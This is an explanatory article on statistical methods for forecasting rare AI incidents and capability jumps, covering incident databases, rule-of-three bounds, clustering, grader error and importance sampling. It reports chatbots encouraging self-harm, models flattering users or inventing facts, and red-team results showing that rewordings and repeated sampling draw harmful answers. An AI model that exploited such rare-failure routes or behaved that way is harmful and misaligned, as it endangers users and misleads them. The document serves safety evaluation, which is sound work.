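# Forecasting rare AI incidents and capability jumps from sparse, changing data

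## What is being forecast, and what standard forecasting assumes

Forecasting rare AI incidents and capability jumps means estimating, from a short and uneven record, how often AI systems will fail in harmful ways and when their abilities will grow much faster than past progress would suggest. Developers need these estimates to decide whether to release a model, and regulators need them after release. Most of the statistical tools come from insurers, reliability engineers and epidemiologists, who developed them for accidents, component failures and disease outbreaks. They are hard to apply to AI because the failures that matter most have seldom or never occurred and the systems change every few months. The European Union's AI Act provides for monitoring of high-risk systems after release but does not specify how to analyse the results, as Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in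 *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*.

### The two targets

An *incident* is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm, or breaks a limit that its operators have set. The fatal crash of an Uber self-driving test car in 2018 is a clear example. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Uber immediately suspended all its autonomous driving after the crash.

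Organisations that collect AI incidents define them differently. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, covers "near harm" as well as harm, so it has an entry for Uber cars that ran red lights, which Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) discuss in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a narrower definition. Its explainer, *Name it to tame it*, uses "incident" only for events that lead to actual harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights or damage to property, and "hazard" for events that are only potentially harmful. Under the OECD's definitions, running a red light without a collision is most naturally a hazard. An agent that reads files outside the folder its operator allowed may count as neither, although its developer would want to know how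 often that happens.

A *capability jump* is a gain in measured ability much larger than the earlier trend predicted. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic described in a system card in April 2026, is a useful borderline case. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, measured its progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from several benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score. They computed a rate of improvement between two models:

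rate of improvement = (new score − old score) / (new release date − old release date)

Mythos scored 161, and Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, scored 145. That is a gain of 43.6 points a year, 2.7 times the rate of 16.4 points a year between the same company's Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At the earlier rate, the gain over those 134 days would have been about 6 points instead of 16. Anterola and colleagues propose that developers treat AI progress as having broken from trend when it accelerates fivefold over at least three months, and the acceleration with Mythos was below that threshold.

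The size of the shortfall is less certain, because the researchers read the scores off a chart and estimated the baseline slope from two models. If the comparison starts from Claude Opus 4.6, released two months before Mythos, the ratio rises to 3.3. Whether a gain counts as a jump depends on the baseline and the multiple required, so a forecaster has to fix both in advance.

Performance on a single skill can change more abruptly than an index. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, gives the example of adding large numbers, where models improved sharply once people prompted them to work step by step. Researchers disagree about how unpredictable such leaps are.

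### Four different questions

Someone who asks how likely an AI incident is may want any of four numbers.

The broadest question is whether a given kind of event will ever happen. Past records help little in answering this for an event without precedent. Anterola and colleagues note that successful sophisticated attacks with biological weapons have a modern frequency of effectively zero, so estimates of how much AI raises the risk rest on structured expert judgement that can't be tested against past outcomes. Abraham and colleagues put harms with no known cases in a separate category, "No Evidenced Occurrence", and caution that an empty record may reflect poor detection.

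How often an event happens per use is a narrower question, and usually the most informative one about safety. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that driverless cars in the United States had about 9.4 reportable incidents per million miles in 2024 and 5.4 in 2025.

A regulator planning its staffing cares more about how many incidents will occur in a period. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (2025) projects this number from the OECD's monthly counts, which peaked at 844 in early 2024. In its worst case, adoption goes unchecked and incidents exceed 2,500 a month by 2030. Strong oversight, its best case, may bring the count below the level at the time of the projection. The gap between these projections comes largely from their assumptions about regulation.

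The last quantity to forecast is the time until the next event. An operator deciding how long a system can run unattended needs this waiting time, but an annual total gives only the average gap between events.

The rate of incidents and the number of incidents can move in opposite directions. For driverless cars, the rate fell by about two fifths between 2024 and 2025, while the number nearly doubled, from 537 to 1,021.

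### Rate, exposure and the Poisson model

The two driverless-car trends are compatible because the cars drove much further. *Exposure* is the amount of use in which an incident could have happened, such as miles, queries or hours of agent work. The *rate* is the number of incidents per unit of exposure. Mengesha and colleagues took the incident counts from crash reports that the US road-safety regulator requires. They estimated that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025 by interpolating and extrapolating from industry figures. The incident counts are therefore much more reliable than the exposure estimates, which is common in AI data.

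A *base rate* is the rate a forecaster starts from before considering evidence about the particular case. For a new driverless fleet, a forecaster might start at the 2025 rate of 5.4 incidents per million miles, then adjust for the fleet's software and the streets it will drive on. To forecast the number of incidents, they also have to forecast exposure, which here is miles driven. If American driverless cars covered 300 million miles in some later year (an invented figure), the 2025 rate would give about 1,620 incidents. If the rate fell again by the same proportion as between 2024 and 2025, there would be about 940.

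The standard model for turning a rate into a forecast is the Poisson distribution. It describes the number of events when each small piece of exposure carries the same small chance of an event, independently of the rest. With μ for the expected count:

μ = rate × exposure

P(exactly k events) = μ^k × exp(−μ) / k!

P(at least one event) = 1 − exp(−μ)

The last line follows from multiplying probabilities. If each query fails with probability p, one query passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent queries all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. For small p, this is very nearly exp(−np), where np is the expected count of failures.

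Take a failure with a probability of one in a million per query.

| Queries | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

If a system has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on each query, the expected number of failures over a million queries is one, but there is a 37% chance of no failures, a 37% chance of exactly one, and a 26% chance of two or more. The expected count grows in proportion to use, whereas the chance of at least one failure soon approaches certainty and no longer distinguishes a bad system from a worse one. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) therefore multiplies a measured failure probability by query volume. Models with comparable benchmark scores can differ by orders of magnitude in the number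 of failures expected at scale.

The same model applies to the other questions. If the system receives 200,000 queries a day, the expected wait for a failure is five days. After five days without a failure, the expected wait is still five days, because under these assumptions a period without failures doesn't make one more likely. For any rate above zero, the chance that the event happens at least once tends to one as use continues, so the "whether" question has little meaning without an end date or a limit on exposure.

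A model that fits the entries in an incident database well may still be a poor guide to how often incidents occur. Abraham and colleagues counted 75 driverless-car incidents in the AI Incident Database over 128 months, an average of 0.59 a month. A Poisson model with that average predicts that 56% of months will have no recorded incidents, and 57% had none. But from 2019 to early 2025, the database's monthly counts had a correlation of only 0.12 with the collision reports that California requires from companies testing driverless cars.

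### What the records contain

Forecasters work from four kinds of record, and a row means something different in each.

In a set of **test samples**, each row is one generated answer to one prompt, with a judge's label. The stress-testing study just described gives each answer a single label, such as safe and coherent, harmful, or gibberish, so its failure rate depends on which labels count as failures. The tester chooses the exposure and so knows it exactly, but the row doesn't show how often real users would send that prompt or what harm would follow. A test sample can also miss a failure altogether. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) found that many queries produce the unwanted behaviour in fewer than one sampled answer in a hundred, so a single sample usually won't show it. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), some combinations of model and question template produced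 no failures within the testing budget, so their failure rate could only be given an upper bound, about 5.3 per million.

A **deployment log** has one row per real conversation or agent run, typically with the time, the model version, the user's messages and what the system produced or did. It shows the actual mix of requests, but most rows have no label for whether anything went wrong, and the log doesn't record what the user did after the session. Outsiders rarely see the rows and instead get summaries, such as OpenAI's statement in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent.

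**Public incident databases** have one row per reported event. Editors at the AI Incident Database give each entry a title, an ID number and a date, preferably that of the event and otherwise that of the earliest harm. The OECD's monitor starts from clusters of news articles about the same event, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Neither database records exposure or unreported events. Technical causes are often missing too; Paeth and colleagues describe reports of driverless-car accidents that have too little detail to tell one failure from another. A single row can also cover many events. When Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, 12 entries for 2025 produced an estimate of between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Almost all of these came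 from two entries that described behaviour across whole platforms.

Capability forecasts usually use a table of **benchmark scores**, where each row lists a model, a benchmark, a score and a date. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that neither the model's underlying ability nor the benchmark's difficulty is observable, so an analyst has to infer both from the scores. A row may also omit the computing power and supporting software the model had during the test. The date is usually the public release date, but the developer may have had the model in-house for some time before that, which matters when estimating improvement per year.

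### Three assumptions, and three kinds of change

Standard forecasting methods assume that there are enough events to estimate a rate, that the events are independent, and that the process producing them stays the same. AI data often include too few events, because the most serious failures have few or no recorded cases. The events are not independent, because millions of people use the same model and one flaw can cause many incidents at once. The data are also *non-stationary*, meaning the underlying rate or trend changes over time, because developers replace models, users find new tasks for them, and journalists' interest rises and falls.

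Dependence between failures can make a forecast wrong even when the average failure rate is right. Suppose that one release in a hundred has a flaw that makes it fail once in 10,000 queries, and that the other ninety-nine never fail. The failure rate averaged over releases is one in a million, as in the table above, and the expected number of failures in a million queries to a randomly chosen release is still one. But the chance of at least one failure is now about 1%, instead of the 63% it would be if failures were independent, and a flawed release will fail about a hundred times. Statisticians call this excess spread in the counts overdispersion, and it cannot be detected from the average rate alone.

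With a changing process, the forecaster has to ask what changed. A count in a public database is the product of three things:

expected recorded incidents = rate × exposure × chance that an incident gets recorded

A new model or safeguard changes the rate. Growth in use changes exposure, and can also change the rate if the new users bring riskier requests. A wave of press coverage or a new reporting law changes the share of incidents that get reported, even if the systems and their use stay the same. A forecaster cannot distinguish these causes using the counts alone, even when the series has a clear changepoint (a date at which it shifts).

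The chatbot case shows how far incident counts, total harm and harm per conversation can diverge. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that American users had about 4 million conversations in 2024 in which they sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and about 12 million in 2025. The estimated share of bad responses fell from around 60% to 8% by the last months of 2025. Multiplying each year's conversations by that year's share of bad responses gives the number in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, which rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database went from two to twelve, and three of those twelve were reports of safety tests. The database count rose sixfold, while estimated harm rose about 1.7 times and harm per conversation fell by nearly half.

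Those estimates rely heavily on figures from OpenAI, which the researchers extrapolated to every other chatbot. When they allowed for the uncertainty, they gave a weight of only 59% to the conclusion that use was growing while harm per use fell. A forecaster who extended the sixfold rise into 2026 would still mostly be projecting a change in what people reported.

Sometimes reporting changes because the method changes. The OECD separately describes how its monitor worked before November 2024, and the projection to 2030 in *Supervision policies* uses data that end in October 2024. Anyone who checks that projection against the monitor's later counts must first establish that the two series measure the same thing.

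## Estimating a failure rate from few or no observed failures

Even when a model passes every test, zero is a poor estimate of its failure rate for planning, because a failure that happens once in 100,000 uses will usually not appear in a test of 10,000. Medicine and reliability engineering have long had the same problem with complications and faults that have not yet occurred. Statisticians in those fields advise reporting an upper bound on the rate instead of zero, as *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) recounts.

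### The rule of three

If n independent tests each fail with the same probability p, they all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p when p is small

This is the rule of three. For other confidence levels, ln(1/δ) replaces the 3, where δ is the accepted chance of a misleading clean run. For example, the 99% bound is 4.6/n. The bound of 5.3 per million in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* corresponds to the upper end of a two-sided 99% interval after a million clean trials, where δ = 0.005.

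After 10,000 tests with no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. At a million uses a day, that rate would mean about 300 failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, but 10,000 tests can't show that. Showing that it is below one in a million, at the same confidence, takes about 3 million tests with no failures.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied this arithmetic to the sets of prompts that developers use to test for harmful answers. Kaur works at the research arm of a security company, but the calculations are easy to check. A clean run, with no harmful answers, on AdvBench, a widely cited set of 520 adversarial prompts, puts the harm rate below 0.57%. With 2,100 prompts, the size of the largest suite in the review, the bound is 0.14%. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 would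 pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time. A clean run is also weak evidence of improvement, because 520 passes favour a rate of one in 2,000 over one in 1,000 by odds of only 1.3 to 1.

The same bound applies to ordinary reliability. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) describes a system in which language models translate written requirements into a formal engineering notation and revise their output until it passes a checker. All 604 cases succeeded, so the bound puts the failure rate below about 0.5% for that mixture of prompts and models.

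These estimates require the number of tests. Kaur examined nine public disclosures by AI developers and found only one result that gave both an exact count of harmful outputs and an exact number of trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported 0% with no denominator or rounding rule may not mean that the count was zero. Published denominators can also mislead. In one of Anthropic's results, each unit is a whole task with 30 attempts, so the number of tasks can't simply be used as n.

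### One or two failures, and the effect of a prior

When a test has produced failures, an exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval extends the same reasoning. The upper end of a 95% interval is the failure rate at which the test would have a 2.5% chance of producing the observed number of failures or fewer. The lower end is the rate at which it would have a 2.5% chance of producing the observed number or more. A one-sided 95% upper bound is calculated like the upper end, but with a 5% chance instead of 2.5%. The following figures are failures per 10,000 uses, estimated from a test of 10,000 uses.

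| Failures seen | Exact 95% interval | One-sided 95% upper bound | Jeffreys 95% upper bound | Jeffreys mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.025 to 5.6 | 4.7 | 3.9 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.24 to 7.2 | 6.3 | 5.5 | 2.5 |

The ends of the exact interval differ by a factor of about 220 after one failure and 30 after two. One failure also raises the number of tests needed to show a rate below one in a million, to 4.7 million in total.

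An exact bound describes how often the procedure misleads, so it doesn't give a 95% probability that the rate is below 3 in 10,000. A Bayesian analysis does give such a probability, but it requires a *prior*, a distribution that expresses what the analyst believed about the rate before the test. The usual choice is a beta distribution with parameters a and b. After k failures in n tests, the updated average is

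mean rate = (k + a) / (n + a + b)

A uniform prior, with a = b = 1, treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The Jeffreys prior, with a = b = ½, puts more weight near 0 and 1. Statisticians favour it as a default because it gives the same answer whether they work with the rate or a transformation of it, such as its logarithm.

With zero failures, the posterior mean is very nearly a/n, so the numerator comes entirely from the prior. Switching from the Jeffreys prior to the uniform prior doubles the estimate, from 0.5 to 1 per 10,000. After ten failures, the same switch raises it by only about 5%.

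A prior based on earlier models has a much larger effect. Suppose an analyst believes, from past releases, that the rate averages one in 100,000, and expresses this as a = 1 and b = 99,999. After 10,000 tests with no failures, the estimate falls to one in 110,000 and the 95% upper bound is 0.27 per 10,000, about one-eleventh of the rule-of-three bound. Almost all of that confidence comes from the belief that the new model resembles the old ones. An analyst who reports such a bound should also show the result under a default prior.

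In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) used the Jeffreys prior only to avoid infinite ratios. Their comparisons divide one rate by another, so they replaced each raw rate with (k + ½)/(n + 1), which is never zero. For a failure nobody has seen, the smoothed value mostly reflects the sample size.

A per-attempt bound can also be falsely reassuring when an agent may try many times. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a 2024 evaluation in which Phuong and colleagues tested whether two Gemini models could complete a dangerous task with four milestones. Each model was started ten times at each milestone and failed every time. Using uniform priors, the reanalysis put the chance of completing the whole task in one run below one in 2,700.

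The reanalysis estimated how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of finishing might exceed 1%, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt. If p is the chance of passing a milestone and every failure sends the agent back to the start, the chance of finishing within B attempts is roughly B × p^4. If the agent keeps each milestone it has passed, the chance is roughly (B × p)^4 / 24, which grows much faster as B increases. At 97.5% confidence, the same forty failures support a limit of 185 attempts under the first rule and only 10 under the second. Both figures assume that an agent in real use is no more likely to pass a milestone than one that testers placed at that milestone, and the test doesn't check this assumption.

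### How much testing can prove

Long before language models, engineers found that demonstrating a very low failure rate can take an impractical amount of testing. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers the requirement that critical systems on civil airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. By the rule of three, showing through testing that a system meets the requirement would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on a single machine.

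Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve this problem. Littlewood and Strigini analysed the test record of a military-style command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Testing finds the frequent faults first, so each later fix removes a smaller part of the remaining risk. In one set of large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and testers can't rule that out without another long test. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that no method then available could validate such reliability in complex software, even by combining testing with other evidence.

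Kalra and Paddock (2016) did the same calculation for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A developer would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving continuously at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

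Measuring a rate takes far longer than bounding it. To estimate a rate to within a fraction d of its value, with 95% confidence, a tester needs to see about (1.96/d)² failures. For a margin of 20%, that is 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles of driving to observe, or about 400 years for the same 100 cars. Similarly, according to *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, estimating a language model's failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million takes about 10 million answers.

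The difficulty is accumulating enough miles, which deployed cars can do quickly. Kalra (2016) noted in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that 10,000 cars could cover the 275 million miles in six weeks. Mengesha and colleagues estimated 187 million miles for American driverless cars in 2025, and at that rate the whole industry would take about a year and a half. But the cars would already be carrying passengers by then, and the total would combine miles from different companies and software versions.

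Testers need fewer runs if they know something about where failures occur. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) considers a program that must fail less than once in a billion runs. Showing this by sampling alone would take about 3 billion runs without a failure. If a formal proof rules out failures on all but a thousandth of the inputs, testers only have to sample from that thousandth, and about 3 million runs without a failure are enough. Nobody can yet prove such things about a language model's answers in general, so researchers sample in ways that make failures more frequent and then correct the estimated rate to account for this.

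Even a very large test bounds the failure rate only on inputs like those it used. Littlewood and Strigini stressed that test cases must be statistically representative of real operation. Kaur compared two harmful-prompt benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to one another as they were to the queries. The benchmark prompts may still resemble what real attackers send, but no public collection of attack traffic is large enough to check.

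### When failures come in clusters

The rule of three also assumes that every test has the same chance of failing. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested several small models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests (about five) when it answered each once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each 10,000 times.

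A single shared failure rate can't explain both numbers. The rate would have to be about 1.3 in 10,000 for 74% of requests to produce a harmful answer at least once in 10,000 tries. One try at each request would then produce 0.04 harmful answers on average, but the observed number was five. The comparison is approximate because the model always chose its most likely next word in the single try, whereas the repeated tries included some randomness. But a gap of more than a hundredfold suggests that some requests are far more likely than others to produce harmful answers.

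Failures on harmless tasks also cluster. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, 82% of one model's errors on an arithmetic problem template came from versions in which 2/7 of the golf balls were blue. A test that left out that fraction would have missed most of the failures.

The standard model for such overdispersed counts is the negative binomial. It lets the underlying rate vary from one group of tests to another according to a gamma distribution, a flexible distribution over positive numbers. If μ is the average expected count for a group, and the shape r describes how similar the groups are, then

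variance of the count = μ + μ²/r

P(no failures) = (1 + μ/r)^(−r)

Both formulas approach the Poisson results, μ and exp(−μ), as r grows. When r is small, a few groups have most of the failures and the rest have almost none.

Suppose r = 1 and all 10,000 tests come from one prompt template. The chance of seeing no failures is 1/(1 + μ), which falls to 5% only when μ reaches 19. The upper bound on the average failure rate across templates is therefore 19 in 10,000 instead of 3. If the tester spreads the same 10,000 tests evenly over ten templates, the bound drops to 3.5 in 10,000. Varying the tests can thus lower the bound more than running more of them. However, a record with no failures contains no information about r, so the tester has to estimate it from earlier failures or assume a value.

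Survey statisticians use a simpler correction, the *design effect*. With m tests in each cluster and a correlation of ρ between results in the same cluster,

effective number of tests = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Kaur's example has 25 prompts per cluster and a correlation of 0.1, which gives a divisor of 3.4. Dividing by it reduces 10,000 tests to about 2,900 and raises the bound from 0.03% to 0.1%. Kaur recommends treating this as a rough guide and fitting a beta-binomial model, which allows each cluster its own failure probability and gives a bound of about 0.06% here.

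The analyst also has to decide what counts as one trial. Anthropic's documentation for Claude 2, an early model, reported harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts, which gives an exact interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But the model had answered each prompt five times. Users experience the failure rate per answer, which Kaur notes can't be calculated from the published figures. When human testers adapt each prompt to the last reply, Kaur counts the whole session as one trial, even if it includes a hundred prompts.

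### Pooling across failure types and models

An analyst who has too few failures of one type can borrow evidence from others. *Partial pooling* treats the rates of several failure types, or of several models, as draws from one common distribution. If that distribution is a gamma with mean a/b, the estimate for a type with k failures in n tests is

estimated rate = (k + a) / (n + b)

This is a weighted average of the type's own rate, k/n, and the group's average, a/b. The weight on the type's own rate is n/(n + b), so the less data a type has, the more its estimate depends on the group's average.

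Suppose past failure types averaged 2 failures per 10,000 uses, and their spread gives a = 2 and b = 10,000. If a new type shows no failures in 1,000 tests, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 30 per 10,000, which is of little use. The pooled estimate is 1.8 per 10,000, and if the new type is like the others, this will usually be closer to the true rate than an estimate of zero.

The same formula can hide an unusually high failure rate. If the new type fails three times in 1,000 tests, its own rate is 30 per 10,000, but the pooled estimate is 4.5 per 10,000. At the group's average rate, three or more failures in 1,000 tests would happen about once in 900 times. The better explanation is that this type doesn't belong with the others, so an analyst should publish the raw counts next to the pooled estimates and investigate any type whose results would be very unlikely under the group's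 distribution.

Production rates from Williams and colleagues show that pooling data across models can suit one failure type and not another. Across four successive GPT-5 models, self-harm violations stayed between 3.7 and 5.6 per 100,000 answers, so earlier models were a good guide to later ones. Extremism violations were 0.1, 2.0, 0.8 and 4.6 per 100,000. With hundreds of thousands of answers per model, partial pooling would preserve most of those differences. With 5,000 answers each, all four models would probably have shown no extremism violations and received the same estimate.

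### Failure types that have not appeared

Pooling needs a list of failure types. For types missing from the list, the *Good–Turing* estimate gives the chance that the next failure will be of a kind nobody has seen:

P(next failure is a new type) ≈ number of types seen exactly once / total number of failures seen

If we set aside each past failure in turn, its type will be missing from the remaining failures only if that type occurred once. The share of past failures whose type occurred once therefore estimates how often a new failure will be of a type not seen before.

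Suppose a log has 40 failures, and six of its failure types occur once each. The estimated probability that the next failure will be of a new type is 6/40, or 15%. If failures of any kind happen once in 10,000 uses, a new type appears about 1.5 times in 100,000 uses. The estimate covers all unseen types together and does not measure how harmful they would be.

The estimate also depends on how finely the analyst divides failures into types. It is 100% if the analyst treats every failure as its own type, and zero if the analyst groups them all as "harmful answer". With no failures, the formula is undefined. The formula assumes that the next failure comes from the same process as the past ones, and a new model or tool can easily change that process.

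The rule of three limits how common a single unseen type could be if that type was chosen in advance. For a bound that holds for M types at once, the 3 becomes ln(M/0.05), or 7.6 for a hundred types. OpenAI allowed for up to ten new types when it set its study's detection threshold of about 0.003%.

### When the grader makes mistakes

Testing at this scale requires an automated grader, usually another language model. Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, and the grader detects 90% of failures but wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless answers. In a million answers, it would flag 9 of the 10 failures and about 100 harmless answers. About 92% of the flags would be false, and the flagged rate would be about eleven times the true failure rate, even though the grader classifies 99.99% of answers correctly.

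If the error rates are known, a standard formula corrects for them:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, the flagged rate is 1.09 in 10,000. Subtracting 1 in 10,000 and dividing by 0.8999 recovers 1 in 100,000.

The correction depends on the difference between two nearly equal numbers, so small errors have large effects. If the analyst assumes a false-alarm rate of 0.9 in 10,000, the corrected estimate doubles to about 2.1 in 100,000. At 1.1 in 10,000, it becomes negative. Measuring the false-alarm rate to within about 10% requires checking around a million harmless answers. The number of flags in a million answers also varies by chance, typically by about 10 in either direction, which is more than the 9 real detections. Even if the error rates are known perfectly, it takes over 5 million answers for the expected number of real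 detections to reach two standard deviations of the flag count.

Having people review the flagged answers usually takes less work, since there are only about 109 in a million, and careful review removes the false alarms. Review doesn't find the failures the grader missed, so the reviewer still has to divide the confirmed count by the detection rate. A run with no flagged failures needs the same adjustment, which raises the rule of three's upper bound from 3/n to 3.3/n with 90% detection and to 6/n with 50%. Detection rates are hardest to measure for the failures that matter most, because few real examples exist to test the grader on.

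Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their reported rates come from graders that may be imperfect. Their lowest extremism rate is 0.1 per 100,000 answers, which a grader with one false alarm per million answers could produce even if there were no real violations.

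## Sampling methods that make rare failures measurable

Even with a perfect grader, measuring a rare failure by direct sampling takes a very large number of answers. For n answers that each fail with probability p, the precision depends on the expected number of failures, np, as it did for driverless cars:

relative error ≈ 1/√(np)

Estimating a failure rate with a relative error of 10% takes about 100 observed failures, or about 100 million answers if one in a million fails. Since the 1950s, statisticians have developed two families of methods that need far fewer answers. Importance sampling draws from a different distribution, in which failures are common, and corrects the estimate for the difference. Splitting keeps the original distribution but uses more of the computation on samples that are moving toward failure.

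### Importance sampling

Let p(x) be the probability that the model under test gives answer x, and let h(x) be 1 if x is a failure and 0 if it isn't. The failure probability P is the sum of p(x) × h(x) over all possible answers. Now let q(x) be the probability that some substitute model gives the same answer. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

P = Σ p(x) × h(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x)

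The right-hand side is an average over the substitute's answers, in which each failure counts as its weight, w(x) = p(x)/q(x), instead of 1. The tester draws k answers from the substitute and calculates

estimate of P = (sum of the weights of the failures) / k

This estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many runs equals P, as long as the substitute can produce every failure the tested model can.

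Suppose the substitute fails 10% of the time and the average weight of its failures is 0.001. A thousand answers contain about 100 failures, their weights add up to 0.1, and the estimate is 0.1/1,000, or 0.0001. If all the weights were equal, its relative error would be about 9.5%. Direct sampling would need about 1.1 million answers to reach the same relative error.

In practice the weights are unequal. A language model generates an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the weight is a product of one ratio per token. Over 200 tokens, ratios of 1.03 multiply to 369 and ratios of 0.97 multiply to 0.002. One answer can therefore have more than 100,000 times the weight of another, even when the two models differ only slightly at each token.

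A few huge weights can make the estimate unreliable. Suppose that 99 of the 100 failures have a weight of 0.0005 and the last has a weight of 0.0505. The estimate is still 0.0001, but about half of it comes from one answer. Without that answer it would be about 0.00005, and with a second one like it, about 0.00015. A common measure of this problem is the effective sample size, (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights). Here it is about 4, whereas it would be 100 if all the weights were equal.

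If the substitute almost never produces one kind of failure, the error is harder to notice. Suppose the tested model fails in two ways, each with a probability of 0.0001, and the substitute produces the second kind only once in 10 million answers. The estimate is still unbiased in theory, because each failure of the second kind gets a weight of 1,000. But if each run has 1,000 answers, about 9,999 runs in 10,000 won't contain the second kind. Those runs will give about half the true probability, with a misleadingly small estimated error, and the remaining run will give an estimate of about 1.

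### Estimates for single requests

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling on the 313 harmful requests described above, drawing answers from a more failure-prone substitute for each model. They estimated each request's *elicitation probability*, the probability that one sampled answer shows the behaviour in question. When they sampled directly, all five open models they tested showed the gap between one try and 10,000 already described for Llama-3.1-8B.

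| Model | Requests with a harmful answer in one try | Requests with a harmful answer in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe after one try, but after 10,000 they differ by ten percentage points.

For each request, the researchers drew 1,000 answers from the substitute and reweighted them to estimate how often failures occurred. The estimates mostly agreed with the share of failures in 10,000 direct answers. Overall, importance sampling matched the direct estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and about 500 were enough for probabilities near one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 direct answers would contain 0.05 failures on average. In a separate test with harmless but leading questions, the researchers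 also used importance sampling to measure how often two of the models flattered the user or invented facts. Its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer behaviour.

The comparison can't validate the smallest estimates because there are too few direct samples. At a probability of one in 1,000, 10,000 answers contain about ten failures, and the exact 95% interval runs from 0.5 to 1.8 per 1,000. The researchers also had to exclude requests where direct sampling found no failures. Yet some of their published estimates are far below one in 1,000, including one of five in a trillion for Phi-4. For the same request, the estimate for Qwen2.5-7B was exactly zero, but it was 14% for one rewording of that request.

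That rewording came from a test of how much phrasing matters. Another language model, Grok-3, rewrote 309 of the requests 25 times each, generally without changing the meaning. For one request, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B was 1.3 in 10 million, but it was 28% for the rewording most likely to produce one. When the researchers directly sampled answers to the rewordings with the highest estimates, harmful answers appeared within fewer tries, so the high estimates are credible even where the low ones are unverified.

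### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting replaces one very rare event with a series of more common ones. It needs a score X that rises as a sample gets closer to failing, with failure defined as X > a. Bréhier (2015), in *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm*, writes the failure probability as a product over rising levels a₁, a₂ and so on up to a:

P(X > a) = P(X > a₁) × P(X > a₂ given X > a₁) × … × P(X > a given X > the level before a)

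Each factor is the share of samples above one level that also exceed the next. The tester draws samples, discards those below the first level and replaces them with copies of the rest. The tester then changes the copies at random so that they spread out above that level, and repeats the process at the next one.

Splitting can estimate the probability of a one-in-a-million event using six levels, each with a conditional probability of 0.1. With 1,000 independent samples per level, the squared relative error of each conditional probability estimate is (1 − 0.1)/(1,000 × 0.1), or 0.009. The six squared errors sum to about 0.054, so the relative error of the final estimate is about 23%. In the ideal case, splitting needs 6,000 samples to reach this precision, while direct sampling needs about 18 million.

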